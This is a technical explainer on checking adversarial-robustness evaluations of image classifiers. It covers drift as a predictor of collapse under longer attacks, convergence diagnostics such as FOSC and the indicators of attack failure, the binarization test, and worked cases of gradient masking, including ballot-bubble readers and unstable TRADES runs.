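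Several of the encoders are closely related, such as five ordinary ResNets of different depths, and may collapse in similar ways, so they may not be independent cases. To account for this, the study resampled the data 10,000 times, each time drawing whole families of encoders and then encoders within each family. The resulting 95% interval for the main correlation runs from +0.423 to +0.945. The relationship is very probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

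For eleven encoders outside the main pool, the correlation was +0.882, again with a wide interval, from +0.479 to nearly 1. The correlation was +0.819 in an ℓ∞ version of the experiment, and +0.717 when the short attack used one restart per step size instead of five.

### Choosing which models to attack for longer

The obvious use for drift is choosing which encoders to test with the long attack. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points between the two budgets. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the most drift would have found 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing the 11 with the highest short-attack survival would have found five, and choosing at random would have found 4.5 on average.

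Drift did better than survival at every cut-off and capacity that Huang and colleagues tried, but with room for 21 encoders, half the pool, it still missed two of the 17.

Low drift suggests that a model's score is stable, but the model may still be weak. In a separate run with a standard cross-entropy attack, a ResNet-18 with fairly low drift went from 39.8% survival at 10 steps to 38.1% at 100. The model was already weak at 10 steps, and an evaluator would have learned almost nothing more about it from the longer attack.

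Dividing the gap between the iterative and one-step drops by L matters a good deal. Without normalization, the gap correlated with collapse at only +0.580, and dividing it by the clean margin instead gave +0.488. An evaluator who has saved the margins but not the gradients therefore loses much of the signal.

The one-step shortfall may deserve more attention than it gets in the study. On the 40 encoders that kept at least 5% survival at 50 steps, median shortfall alone had a rank correlation of +0.776 with collapse, close to drift's +0.805. Computing shortfall takes one gradient and one perturbed image, with no iterative attack. Drift does add information, since its correlation with collapse was still +0.694 with shortfall held constant. With drift held constant, shortfall's correlation was +0.316, and its interval included zero. Shortfall still looks like a reasonable first screen for a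 very large collection of models.

The coordinates can also be used to score individual images. The score, drift minus m, is high when the attack gained a lot by turning and left little margin. The image in the worked example scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In pairs of survivors where the long attack later broke only one, the broken image had the higher score about 82% of the time. The score is good enough for deciding which images to attack first, but not for declaring the others safe.

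### When shortfall and drift cancel

Shortfall and drift enter the identity with opposite signs, so equal amounts of each leave m unchanged. For example, two images might both have M = 3.0 and L = 2.0. On the first, the single step lowers the margin by the predicted 2.0 and ten steps of PGD lower it no further, so shortfall and drift are both zero. On the second, the single step lowers the margin by only 0.4, but PGD changes direction and lowers it by 2.0, so shortfall and drift are both 0.8. Both images have a remaining margin of 1.0 and m = 0.5, so they would appear at the same point on a margin plot.

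The two surviving images are unlikely to hold up equally well under a longer attack. The margin around the first follows the linear prediction, so the attack has probably done most of the damage it can. Around the second, the prediction was badly wrong and the attack made all its progress by changing direction, so a longer attack is more likely to do further damage. Huang and colleagues call the first kind of image flat and the second a case of cancellation.

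They tested the idea on one encoder, DeiT3 ViT-B/16, using images whose drift and shortfall differed by no more than 0.1 and whose slack lay between 1 and 4. Under the 200-step attack, 11 of the 12 flat images survived (91.7%), compared with 6 of the 18 cancellation images (33.3%). Narrower ranges of slack gave similar gaps, but they reuse many of the same images and so add little independent support.

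In a larger comparison, images on five encoders that had survived a 200-step attack were put through a 500-step attack. None of the 478 flat images failed, but 79 of the 283 cancellation images (27.9%) did. The failure rate was 9.9% for images with a large shortfall but little drift, and 7.2% for images with much drift but little shortfall. The groups were not matched for remaining margin, and cancellation images tend to be close to the boundary, so their smaller margins may explain some of the difference.

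Differences in drift and shortfall also cancel out between whole encoders. DINO ViT-S/16 and SwinV2-Tiny have almost the same median difference between drift and shortfall, but SwinV2-Tiny has 0.59 more drift, and its collapse was 37.4 points larger.

### Repairing a fragile encoder

If drift causes collapse, training that reduces drift should help prevent it. Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of fine-tuning on ViT-B/16 and on Swin-B, another transformer. Both methods trained only the head and a small set of added weights, and left the rest of the encoder fixed. One used local-linearity regularisation, a penalty from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) that discourages curvature near the training images. The other penalised drift directly and added terms to stop slack and shortfall from shrinking.

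| Encoder and method | Change in drift | Change in slack | Change in survival at 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, local linearity | −0.49 | +0.08 | +27.9 points |
| ViT-B/16, coordinate penalty | −0.34 | +0.40 | +33.3 points |
| Swin-B, local linearity | −1.02 | −0.60 | +7.5 points |
| Swin-B, coordinate penalty | −0.54 | 0.00 | +25.7 points |

Local-linearity training reduced drift more on both encoders but improved survival less. On Swin-B it also reduced slack considerably, which offset much of the benefit of lower drift. Training a model to minimise drift alone could cause the same problem.

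Neither method fully solved the problem. On ViT-B/16, local-linearity training reduced the drop between 10 and 200 steps from 52.9 points to 38.9, and the coordinate penalty reduced it to 35.2.

### How far the finding reaches

The attacks in this study were very small, with a main ℓ∞ radius of 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the 4/255 that researchers normally use for ImageNet. Huang and colleagues chose radii at which a useful number of images would survive the short attack, because an encoder with no survivors cannot collapse. As they raised the ℓ∞ radius from 0.25/255 to 1/255, median survival at 10 steps fell from 66.7% to 6.2%, and drift's correlation with collapse fell from +0.842 to +0.388. At 4/255, encoders of this kind would probably have so few survivors that there would be almost no collapse to predict.

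Most models with survivors at 4/255 are adversarially trained, and the main pool contained no adversarially trained models. The study compared four robust encoders with standard counterparts of the same architecture, and all four robust encoders had zero collapse. Their median slack was higher by 4 to 39, so a radius of 0.25 posed little threat to them. The result is encouraging for those encoders at that radius, but it doesn't test drift because there was no collapse to rank.

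At realistic radii, adding steps may matter less for adversarially trained models than changing the attack. In *MemLoss*, Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255. Increasing the PGD steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 52.23% to 52.10%. Another network trained with the same method kept 52.97% accuracy under 40-step PGD with five restarts and 49.79% under AutoAttack. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four adversarially trained ImageNet models with a similar pattern. One of them, a ViT-B/16, kept 52.2% accuracy under 100-step PGD at 4/255 and 49.7% under AutoAttack. Drift from a short PGD run may be a poor predictor of such losses, which come from different attacks as well as longer ones.

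Defended models can still lose most of their accuracy under a stronger attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined a published CIFAR-10 defence that combined several networks and had a reported accuracy of 48.4% under attack. Tripling the attack's step size reduced this to 26%, 50 iterations reduced it to 20%, and 250 iterations to 10%. Adversarial training can also fail if the attack used in training is too weak. In the experiments of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, networks trained against only one or two PGD steps had 0.0% accuracy under the strongest evaluation. Models like these would be a much better test of drift than the four robust encoders.

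The drift result may not carry over unchanged. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* measured how closely the gradient directions of successive PGD steps agreed, which also indicates whether an attack is changing direction. The measure was similar across adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy. That study used small networks on images of clothing and did not try to predict collapse, so it doesn't contradict the drift result, but it suggests that the shape of an attack's path can be less informative once a model is robust. The clean margin, by contrast, seems to be more informative for robust models. Ngnawé and colleagues found it useful for spotting fragile images in most of their adversarially trained models, whereas median slack, the clean margin divided by L, had a correlation of −0.020 with collapse among the 42 standard encoders.

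Drift also depends on the short attack making some progress. Image E in the margin plot kept 4.9 of its clean margin of 5.0, so the whole attack removed only 0.1, and the single step cannot have removed more than that. If the gradient had predicted a drop of 4.0, the shortfall would be at least 0.975, and drift would be at most 0.025 unless the single step had raised the margin. A ranking by drift would therefore put E among the safest images, even if the attack had merely stalled. The large shortfall is the only warning in the coordinates, and it disappears if the gradient is misleadingly small, because L then shrinks and the image appears to have very large slack.

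## Checking that the attack converged

An evaluator who suspects that an attack stalled, as it may have on image E, can look at the attack's loss at every step. PGD already computes these losses to get the gradients, so saving them takes little extra work. A plot of the losses, called a loss trace, often shows that the search was unfinished, and checking the gradients can help explain why.

### Reading the loss trace

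The trace plots the loss against the step number, with one curve per image. Plotting a few dozen of the surviving images individually is better than plotting an average over the whole test set, which can look level even if a tenth of the runs are still climbing. The evaluator should also plot the margin, because cross-entropy can rise without bringing an image closer to misclassification.

When an attack has converged, its loss trace rises quickly at first and then stays level for many steps. If the loss is still rising at the last step, the attack needs more or larger steps. If the loss jumps up and down, the evaluator can run the network twice on the same image to check whether the model itself is random. If it isn't, the evaluator can halve the step size. The trace will become smoother if the steps were overshooting, and will probably stay erratic if the loss surface is jagged.

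The loss at which an attack levels off is a poor guide to whether it has converged. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) ran a PGD attack on 20 CIFAR-10 images and found that each image's loss settled at a widely different value.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn the visual check into a number. For an attack of n steps that tries to raise the loss, let Bₜ be the highest loss reached by step t. Then

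D = (Bₙ − Bₙ₋ₖ) / (Bₙ − B₀)

is the share of the total improvement that came in the last k steps. They set k to 10 and treat a run as unfinished if D is at least 1%. Here are four possible traces from a 50-step attack.

| Trace | Loss at start | Best by step 40 | Best by step 50 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelled off | 0.20 | 1.798 | 1.800 | 0.1% |
| Still climbing | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 20% |
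| Erratic, highest at step 23 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0% |
| Flat from the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0/0 |

Only the climbing trace triggers the rule. The rule misses the erratic trace because its best loss did not improve in the last ten steps, although shorter steps might have reached a higher loss. On the flat trace the attack never moved, so D is undefined, and code that treats 0/0 as zero will report perfect convergence. Pintor and colleagues report an average D of 0.00000 both for a network whose gradients had vanished and for one that they had attacked properly. A low D therefore has to be read together with the trace.

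### Checking the gradients

If a trace is flat from the start, a problem with the gradient is the likely cause. The evaluator should count the images for which every entry of the gradient is exactly zero, and those for which the computation returns an error or an invalid number. Very large logits can cause these failures, as can components such as JPEG compression, which rounds values and so has no useful derivative. Gradients are worth checking along the attack's path as well as at the clean images, because PGD can start where the loss has a slope and then move into a region where it is flat.

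Standard PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so small gradients don't weaken it, but they can severely weaken a version that omits the sign operation. Pintor and colleagues found this omission in the evaluation of a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples. Restoring the sign operation and doubling the number of steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 77% to 1%.

A gradient can also be nonzero but wrong. For a direction v of length 1, the gradient predicts that the loss will change at a rate of v · ∇L, called the directional derivative. The evaluator can measure the same slope without using the gradient, by running the network a small distance η to either side of the image and computing the finite difference

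[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η.

Suppose the predicted slope is 2.0 and η is 0.01. Losses of 1.02 and 0.98 on the two sides give a measured slope of 2.0, which matches the prediction. Losses of 1.003 and 0.997 give a slope of only 0.3. The mismatch may come from a bug, from a component whose derivative the attack only approximates, or from a loss that is jagged at that scale. If the model is randomized, both runs must use the same random draws. The evaluator should also try several values of η, because the loss's curvature can distort the measurement when η is large, and rounding error can distort it when η is very small.

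The choice of direction can make the test meaningless. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025), which is unrelated to the drift coordinate, used this check on an ImageNet defence that passes images through randomly chosen learned filters. The median gradient length was 1.67. Along ten random directions per image, the median mismatch between the two slopes was 0.005 to 0.008, depending on η. Guesmi and Shafique took this as evidence that the gradients were informative.

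However, an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The typical slope along it is only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004. The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope being checked, and a faulty routine that returned all zeros would have done about as well. If v instead points along the gradient, the predicted slope is 1.67, and a mismatch of 0.008 would be good evidence that the gradient is right.

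### How much further the loss could rise

A level trace shows that the attack has stopped improving, but the steps may simply have been badly chosen. Wang and colleagues proposed a measure that uses the gradient at the attack's final image to estimate how much room for improvement is left. They call it the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let xₖ be the final image, g the gradient of the loss there, and X the set of images within the perturbation radius. Then

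FOSC(xₖ) = max ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ over all x in X,

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of pixel values entry by entry and adding up the results. The bracketed quantity is the rise in loss that the gradient predicts if the attack moves from xₖ to x. Staying at xₖ gives zero, so the FOSC can't be negative. A value near zero means that, as far as the gradient can tell, no permitted move would raise the loss. A high value signals trouble.

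Under an ℓ∞ limit the maximum has a simple form. Let x₀ be the clean image, d the perturbation that the attack found, and u any permitted perturbation, so that xₖ = x₀ + d and x = x₀ + u. Substituting these gives

⟨x − xₖ, g⟩ = ⟨u, g⟩ − ⟨d, g⟩.

Only u can vary, and each of its entries can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others. The best choice for pixel i is therefore ε · sign(gᵢ), which contributes ε|gᵢ|. Adding up the pixels gives

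FOSC(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨d, g⟩.

A pixel adds nothing to the total if its gradient is zero or if it has already moved the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

For the line classifier, if the loss is the score with its sign reversed, each of the four gradient entries is −0.5, so ‖g‖₁ is 2. With ε = 0.06, two steps of 0.02 change every pixel by −0.04, and the FOSC is 0.06 × 2 − 4 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.04. The third step raises the loss by the same amount, taking the score from 0.02 to −0.02 and the FOSC to zero. The match is exact only because this classifier is linear.

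To test the measure on a real network, Wang and colleagues ran a 10-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 test images and divided the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. The groups with lower FOSC had higher average loss and lower accuracy, in a roughly linear relationship. For the 20 images they followed individually, FOSC fell steadily towards zero during the attack, regardless of where the loss settled. FOSC is therefore easier to compare across images than the loss is.

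The FOSC is also zero when the gradient vanishes, so an attack that never moved gets a perfect score. The evaluator has to check the size of the gradient first. The FOSC can also stay above zero after an attack has converged, because the formula ignores the legal brightness range. A black pixel can't get any darker, but if darkening it would raise the loss, it adds to the FOSC however long the attack runs. Replacing −ε and ε with each pixel's actual limits fixes this. The FOSC has the units of the loss, so rescaling the logits changes it, and a threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

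### Whether the gradient keeps changing direction

Step-wise gradient cosine similarity measures how consistently the gradients point the same way during an attack. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, who track both this measure and the FOSC during training, credit it to Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*. With sᵢ as the signs of the gradient at step i of a k-step attack, it is

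SGCS = [1 / (k(k − 1))] Σ cos(sᵢ, sⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different steps. The evaluator then averages the result over the test images. If no entry is zero, the cosine of two sign patterns is the share of pixels on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two patterns that agree on three pixels out of four have a similarity of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

Here a low value signals trouble, whereas for the FOSC a high value does. In one dimension the two measures are directly connected. If the gradient's sign never changes, PGD with enough steps keeps moving the same way until it reaches the edge of the permitted range, where the FOSC is zero. A positive FOSC therefore means the sign changed at least once. Li, Liang and colleagues prove only this one-dimensional case, so for real images the connection is an intuition.

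Low similarity can also occur when the attack is working properly. Once PGD reaches a peak, a fixed step size makes it jump from one side to the other, so the gradient signs keep reversing after the search is over. The path to the lowest margin may also be curved, so the attack has to turn to follow it. The measure is most useful for comparing similar models under the same attack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) proposes a simpler, related measure that compares the gradient at the clean image with the direction of the perturbation that PGD eventually finds.

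### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues combine D with five other indicators, each designed to detect a known way for gradient attacks to fail. Two of the indicators have numerical thresholds, and the rest are yes-or-no.

| Indicator | Triggers when | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the derivative of the faulty component |
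| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over many random draws |
| 3. Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned an image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| 4. Incomplete optimization | D is at least 1% over the last ten steps | Use more steps or longer ones |
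| 5. Transfer failure | The final image fools a substitute model but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Change the loss |

The usual fix for the first indicator is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real component to compute the prediction, but computes the gradient using the derivative of a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged. The usual fix for the second is expectation over transformation (EoT), which averages the gradient over the model's random choices or over small random changes to the image.

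Raising the 10% threshold to as much as 30% would not have changed the result. The two models with noisy losses had average changes of 41% and 100%, and the others stayed at about 3% or below.

Silent success occurs when an attack's code returns the last image even though only an earlier one was adversarial. The PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) worked this way. Other differences between libraries also affect results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attack implementations under equal computing budgets, scoring each by how close it came to the best combined result of all the attacks. AutoPGD, the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

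The order of the tests saves computation. The evaluator checks indicators 1 and 2 on a few images before running the attack, to avoid attacking the whole test set with useless gradients. After the attack, the evaluator checks indicators 3 to 5. If these show no problem and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack on a few images.

### Evaluations that the indicators caught

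Pintor and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of several published defences and then applied the fixes. Each accuracy in the table comes from 100 test images, so one percentage point represents one image.

| Defence | Indicators triggered | Original robust accuracy | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
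| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | 1, 5 | 74% | 1% |
| Adversarial training | none | 48% | no fix needed |

Defensive distillation trains a network to give such extreme probabilities that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Computing the attack's loss directly from the logits was enough to break it. AutoPGD, a more sophisticated attack, still left 99% accuracy when it used cross-entropy, which was more than the original attack left. With the DLR loss, which uses only logits, it left 0%.

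The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, which makes the loss jump between neighbouring images. On 23% of the images, the original attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it. The repaired attack averaged the loss over 2,000 nearby points, ran for longer and returned the best image it found. After these repairs, indicators 4 and 6 still triggered on some images, so the true robust accuracy is probably below 9%.

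*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* had already weakened ensemble diversity, the defence that uses several networks, by adding steps to the attack. The defence's original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD, and indicator 4 triggered on every image. This was certain to happen because the indicator uses the last ten steps, which are the whole run in a ten-step attack, so D is 100% whenever the loss rises at all. Running PGD for 100 steps reduced accuracy to 0%.

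The ensemble and the adversarially trained network both started at 48%, so an evaluator could not have known from robust accuracy alone which result to trust. The evaluation of the adversarially trained network had already used 100 steps of PGD, and no indicator triggered. Its 48% is therefore much better supported than the ensemble's, though it is still an upper bound.

### When an attack with no limit still fails

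Pintor and colleagues also used AutoPGD to test six published robust models, most of them from RobustBench. Indicators 1 to 5 did not trigger for any of the models, but indicator 6 triggered for all six. The unconstrained attack failed on all ten test images for one model, and on two to five of the ten for each of the others. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable.

Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, an adversarial example always exists, because the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class. If the unconstrained attack fails, its search must therefore have got stuck. But it may have got stuck far outside the 8/255 radius, in a region that the ordinary attack never visits, so the failure doesn't prove that there is an adversarial example within 8/255. Likewise, a failure on four images out of ten doesn't mean that robust accuracy is 40 points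 too high.

The result also depends on the attack. Gomes ran unconstrained PGD on three of the same six models and reduced the accuracy of each to 0%, so the failures more likely came from the settings of the unconstrained AutoPGD run than from the models. The failures are a good reason to try other losses and step sizes, but weak evidence against the published accuracies.

In the same study, another defence, adversarial interpolation, kept 4% accuracy under unconstrained PGD, a warning that the attack was not working properly. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 73.5% under PGD but only 39% under AutoAttack, which confirmed that PGD was too weak. A similar defence, feature scattering, fell to 0% under unconstrained PGD, as it should, but its accuracy at 8/255 was still 67.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. Passing the unconstrained test therefore doesn't show that an attack works well within the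 radius.

### Planting an adversarial example

When an ordinary attack fails, the evaluator doesn't know whether an adversarial example exists. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) remove this uncertainty by altering the network so that one certainly exists. An attack that can't find it is too weak to support a claim of robustness. They call this the binarization test because the altered network has only two classes. For each test image, the test works as follows.

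1. Create 999 random variations of the image well within the perturbation radius, and one at the very edge, in a corner of the ℓ∞ box.
2. Run the clean image and all the variations through the network up to its last layer, and save the features.
3. Train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner variations in one class and the corner image in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this test image.
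4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits have the same range as the original ones, and move its decision boundary close to the corner image, which leaves only a small region to find.
5. Attack the clean image with exactly the code and settings from the original evaluation.

The corner image lies within the radius and belongs to the other class, so it is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds this or any other adversarial example, and the pass mark is 0.95. The evaluator also tries about as many random perturbations as the attack makes queries. If the random perturbations succeed nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy.

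Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of these 11 defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack scored 0.04. The code had left a normalisation layer in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. Correcting this and increasing the attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

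The other defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. The test has two versions for such defences. In one, the planted example is an image that the detector accepts, and in the other, the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. An attack designed to fool the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

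Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack pushed images away from the class that the network predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The bug has no effect in the test because the altered network classifies every clean image correctly, so the two classes are always the same. The other flawed evaluation was of feature scattering, which also passed the unconstrained check. In its test, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test any harder.

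How hard to make the test is partly a matter of judgement, because even a good attack may miss a planted region that is too small. For one defence, three attacks left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the boundary was moved closer to the corner image, the test scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.0. The paper recommends starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The comparison with random guessing is essential because an evaluator could otherwise ease the test until any attack passes.

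### Current use and remaining gaps

Standard tools now include parts of this approach. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness or zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than the gradient attacks. Many evaluators rely on such safeguards. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, uses AutoAttack and names its automatic convergence checks as one reason for its popularity. But automatic adjustment does not guarantee convergence. On the k-winners-take-all defence, AutoPGD with cross-entropy triggered indicator 4 on 21% of the images.

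Jung and Szyller (2026) used mislabelled training images in a method that resembles the binarization test, since both plant a weakness and then look for it. But Jung and Szyller aim to find weak points in the defence, and they assume their 20-step attack is strong enough. If the attack fails to restore an image's original label, the network may be robust around that image or the attack may have stalled, so their method needs its own convergence checks.

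Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can rule out certain known bugs but can't show that a program has none. An attack can have accurate gradients, a flat loss trace and a FOSC of zero, and still have stopped at a local maximum of the loss when a higher one exists within the radius.

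## Comparing attacks to expose gradient masking

A converged attack may still have missed adversarial examples because it followed misleading gradients. To check, the evaluator can attack the same images again with a method that doesn't use those gradients, or uses them differently. If an attack that should be weaker succeeds on images where the first one failed, the model is probably masking its gradients.

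### How gradients come to mislead an attack

A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, or a defence's design can make masking unavoidable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* calls the second case "obfuscated gradients" and describes three kinds.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. They come from components without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical error.
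- Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices each time they run, for example by resizing the image at random. The gradient from one run describes a version of the model that the next run won't use.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations. Some defences clean up an image with an optimization loop before classifying it, and the gradient picks up another factor on every pass. Over 50 passes, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00001 of its size, and a factor of 1.2 enlarges it about 9,000 times.

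BPDA and EoT, described in the previous section, deal with shattered and stochastic gradients. For a cleaning loop g, the attacker instead looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then searches over z rather than pixels and never has to differentiate g.

Seven of nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training.

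Inspecting a model for suspicious components can miss gradient masking. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong masking in a fully differentiable model. The cause was an ordinary convolutional network placed in front of the classifier, with a skip connection that adds the network's input to its output.

### Five results that should not happen

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also lists five warning signs, and cautions that they may not cover every case of masking.

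A one-step attack such as FGSM should not fool the classifier on more images than PGD, which recomputes the gradient after every step. If it does, PGD has probably got stuck, but the evaluator should first check that PGD can reach the edge of the permitted region. If the limit is 8/255, FGSM can reach it in one step, while ten PGD steps of 0.5/255 cover only 5/255. The comparison does not reveal gradient masking when the gradient at the clean image is zero, because neither attack then moves.

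White-box attacks have all the information that black-box attacks have and more, so a black-box attack that succeeds more often is a sign of gradient masking. But a black-box attack that is too weak or makes too few queries can also fail against a model with masked gradients, and then the comparison won't reveal the masking.

If random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks fail, that is a sign of gradient masking. Finding none is almost no evidence of robustness, because random sampling very often misses adversarial examples that exist. Suppose the margin on a CIFAR-10 image is linear and each of the 3,072 pixel values has the same influence, w. Moving every value by ε in the worst direction lowers the margin by 3,072wε. Moving each value up or down by ε at random typically changes the margin by only √3,072 · wε, or about 55wε,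 because most of the changes cancel. If the clean margin is 1,536wε, a good attack can eliminate it using half the permitted radius, but a random change would have to be about 28 times its typical size to do the same.

An attack with no limit on the size of the change should succeed on every image. It can also succeed on a masked model, as it did on feature scattering, because gradients that are useless near the image may be informative further away.

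Raising the radius should break more images, since the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. A failure to do so can be a sign of gradient masking, but some evaluation code hides it. In *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested a small quantum classifier of power-grid data and kept the strongest attack from each smaller radius as a candidate at the larger ones. That improves the estimate at each radius, but it also ensures that the loss never falls as the radius grows, so the results are worth checking before attacks are carried over.

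A stronger attack can reduce accuracy less than a weaker one even when gradients are not masked. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked an object detector, a model that draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image. Ten steps of PGD cut its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detectors, by 92.0%, while 100 steps of AutoPGD, the stronger attack, cut it by only 89.4%. But the attacks were minimizing the total confidence of the detections, and AutoPGD did this much better, removing 89.0% of the detections against 29.0% for PGD. Kang and Baek conclude that the gradients were informative. Before suspecting masking, an evaluator should compare the attacks on the loss they optimize as well as on accuracy.

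### Ballot readers with zero gradients

Masking can occur in a network that has no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to label 40-by-50-pixel images of scanned ballot bubbles as "mark" (filled in by the voter) or "non-mark". One network, a ResNet-20, reached 99.98% accuracy on clean validation images.

Mahmood and colleagues attacked this network with AutoPGD on the cross-entropy loss, at radii up to 255/255. At 255/255 the attacker can replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so accuracy should fall to 0%, but it stayed at 100%. When they ran PGD on 500 marks and 500 non-marks, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images.

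The zero gradients came from rounding. For one image of a mark, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. Softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic rounded to zero, leaving exactly 1 for the true class. This made the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero at the last layer, and therefore at every earlier layer and at the pixels. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, so its wrong class had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. Its gradient was tiny but not zero, which is enough for PGD.

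Mahmood and colleagues switched to the DLR loss but dropped its denominator because it needs a third class, so the attack optimized the logit margin directly. The table gives accuracy under AutoPGD with each loss. The "clear" training set contains only blank and filled bubbles, and the "mixed" set adds artificial marks that are hard to classify.

| Network and training set | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
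|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, mixed | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Cross-entropy | 100% | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, mixed | Margin | 100% | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |

Under the cross-entropy attack, the ResNet-20 trained on the mixed set appeared to become more robust as the radius grew from 4/255 to 16/255, but the margin-loss attack fooled it on every image at the smallest radius. The ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles, by contrast, was robust to small changes, and the 100% robust accuracy measured with the masked attack at 16/255 was nearly correct. Zero gradients are therefore a sign that an evaluation is unreliable, but finding the size of the error requires an attack that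 works.

More attacks with the same loss would not have solved the problem. FGSM, ordinary PGD and another iterative attack, all using cross-entropy, also failed against a ResNet-20 on some images at radius 255/255. A linear classifier had no zero gradients on these bubble images, and its accuracy was the same under both losses at every radius.

### TRADES runs that only look robust

Li and colleagues found gradient masking in some TRADES training runs but not in others. In TRADES, β is the weight of the divergence penalty relative to the cross-entropy on clean images. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10, with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. The two runs in the table differ only in their random seed.

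| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| AutoPGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (all four above) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Under AutoAttack, the unstable run is only about half as robust as the regular run, but an evaluator who saw only the first two rows would choose it because it is better on both. Square Attack did about as well as 10-step PGD on the regular run, but it broke more images than any of the gradient attacks on the unstable run.

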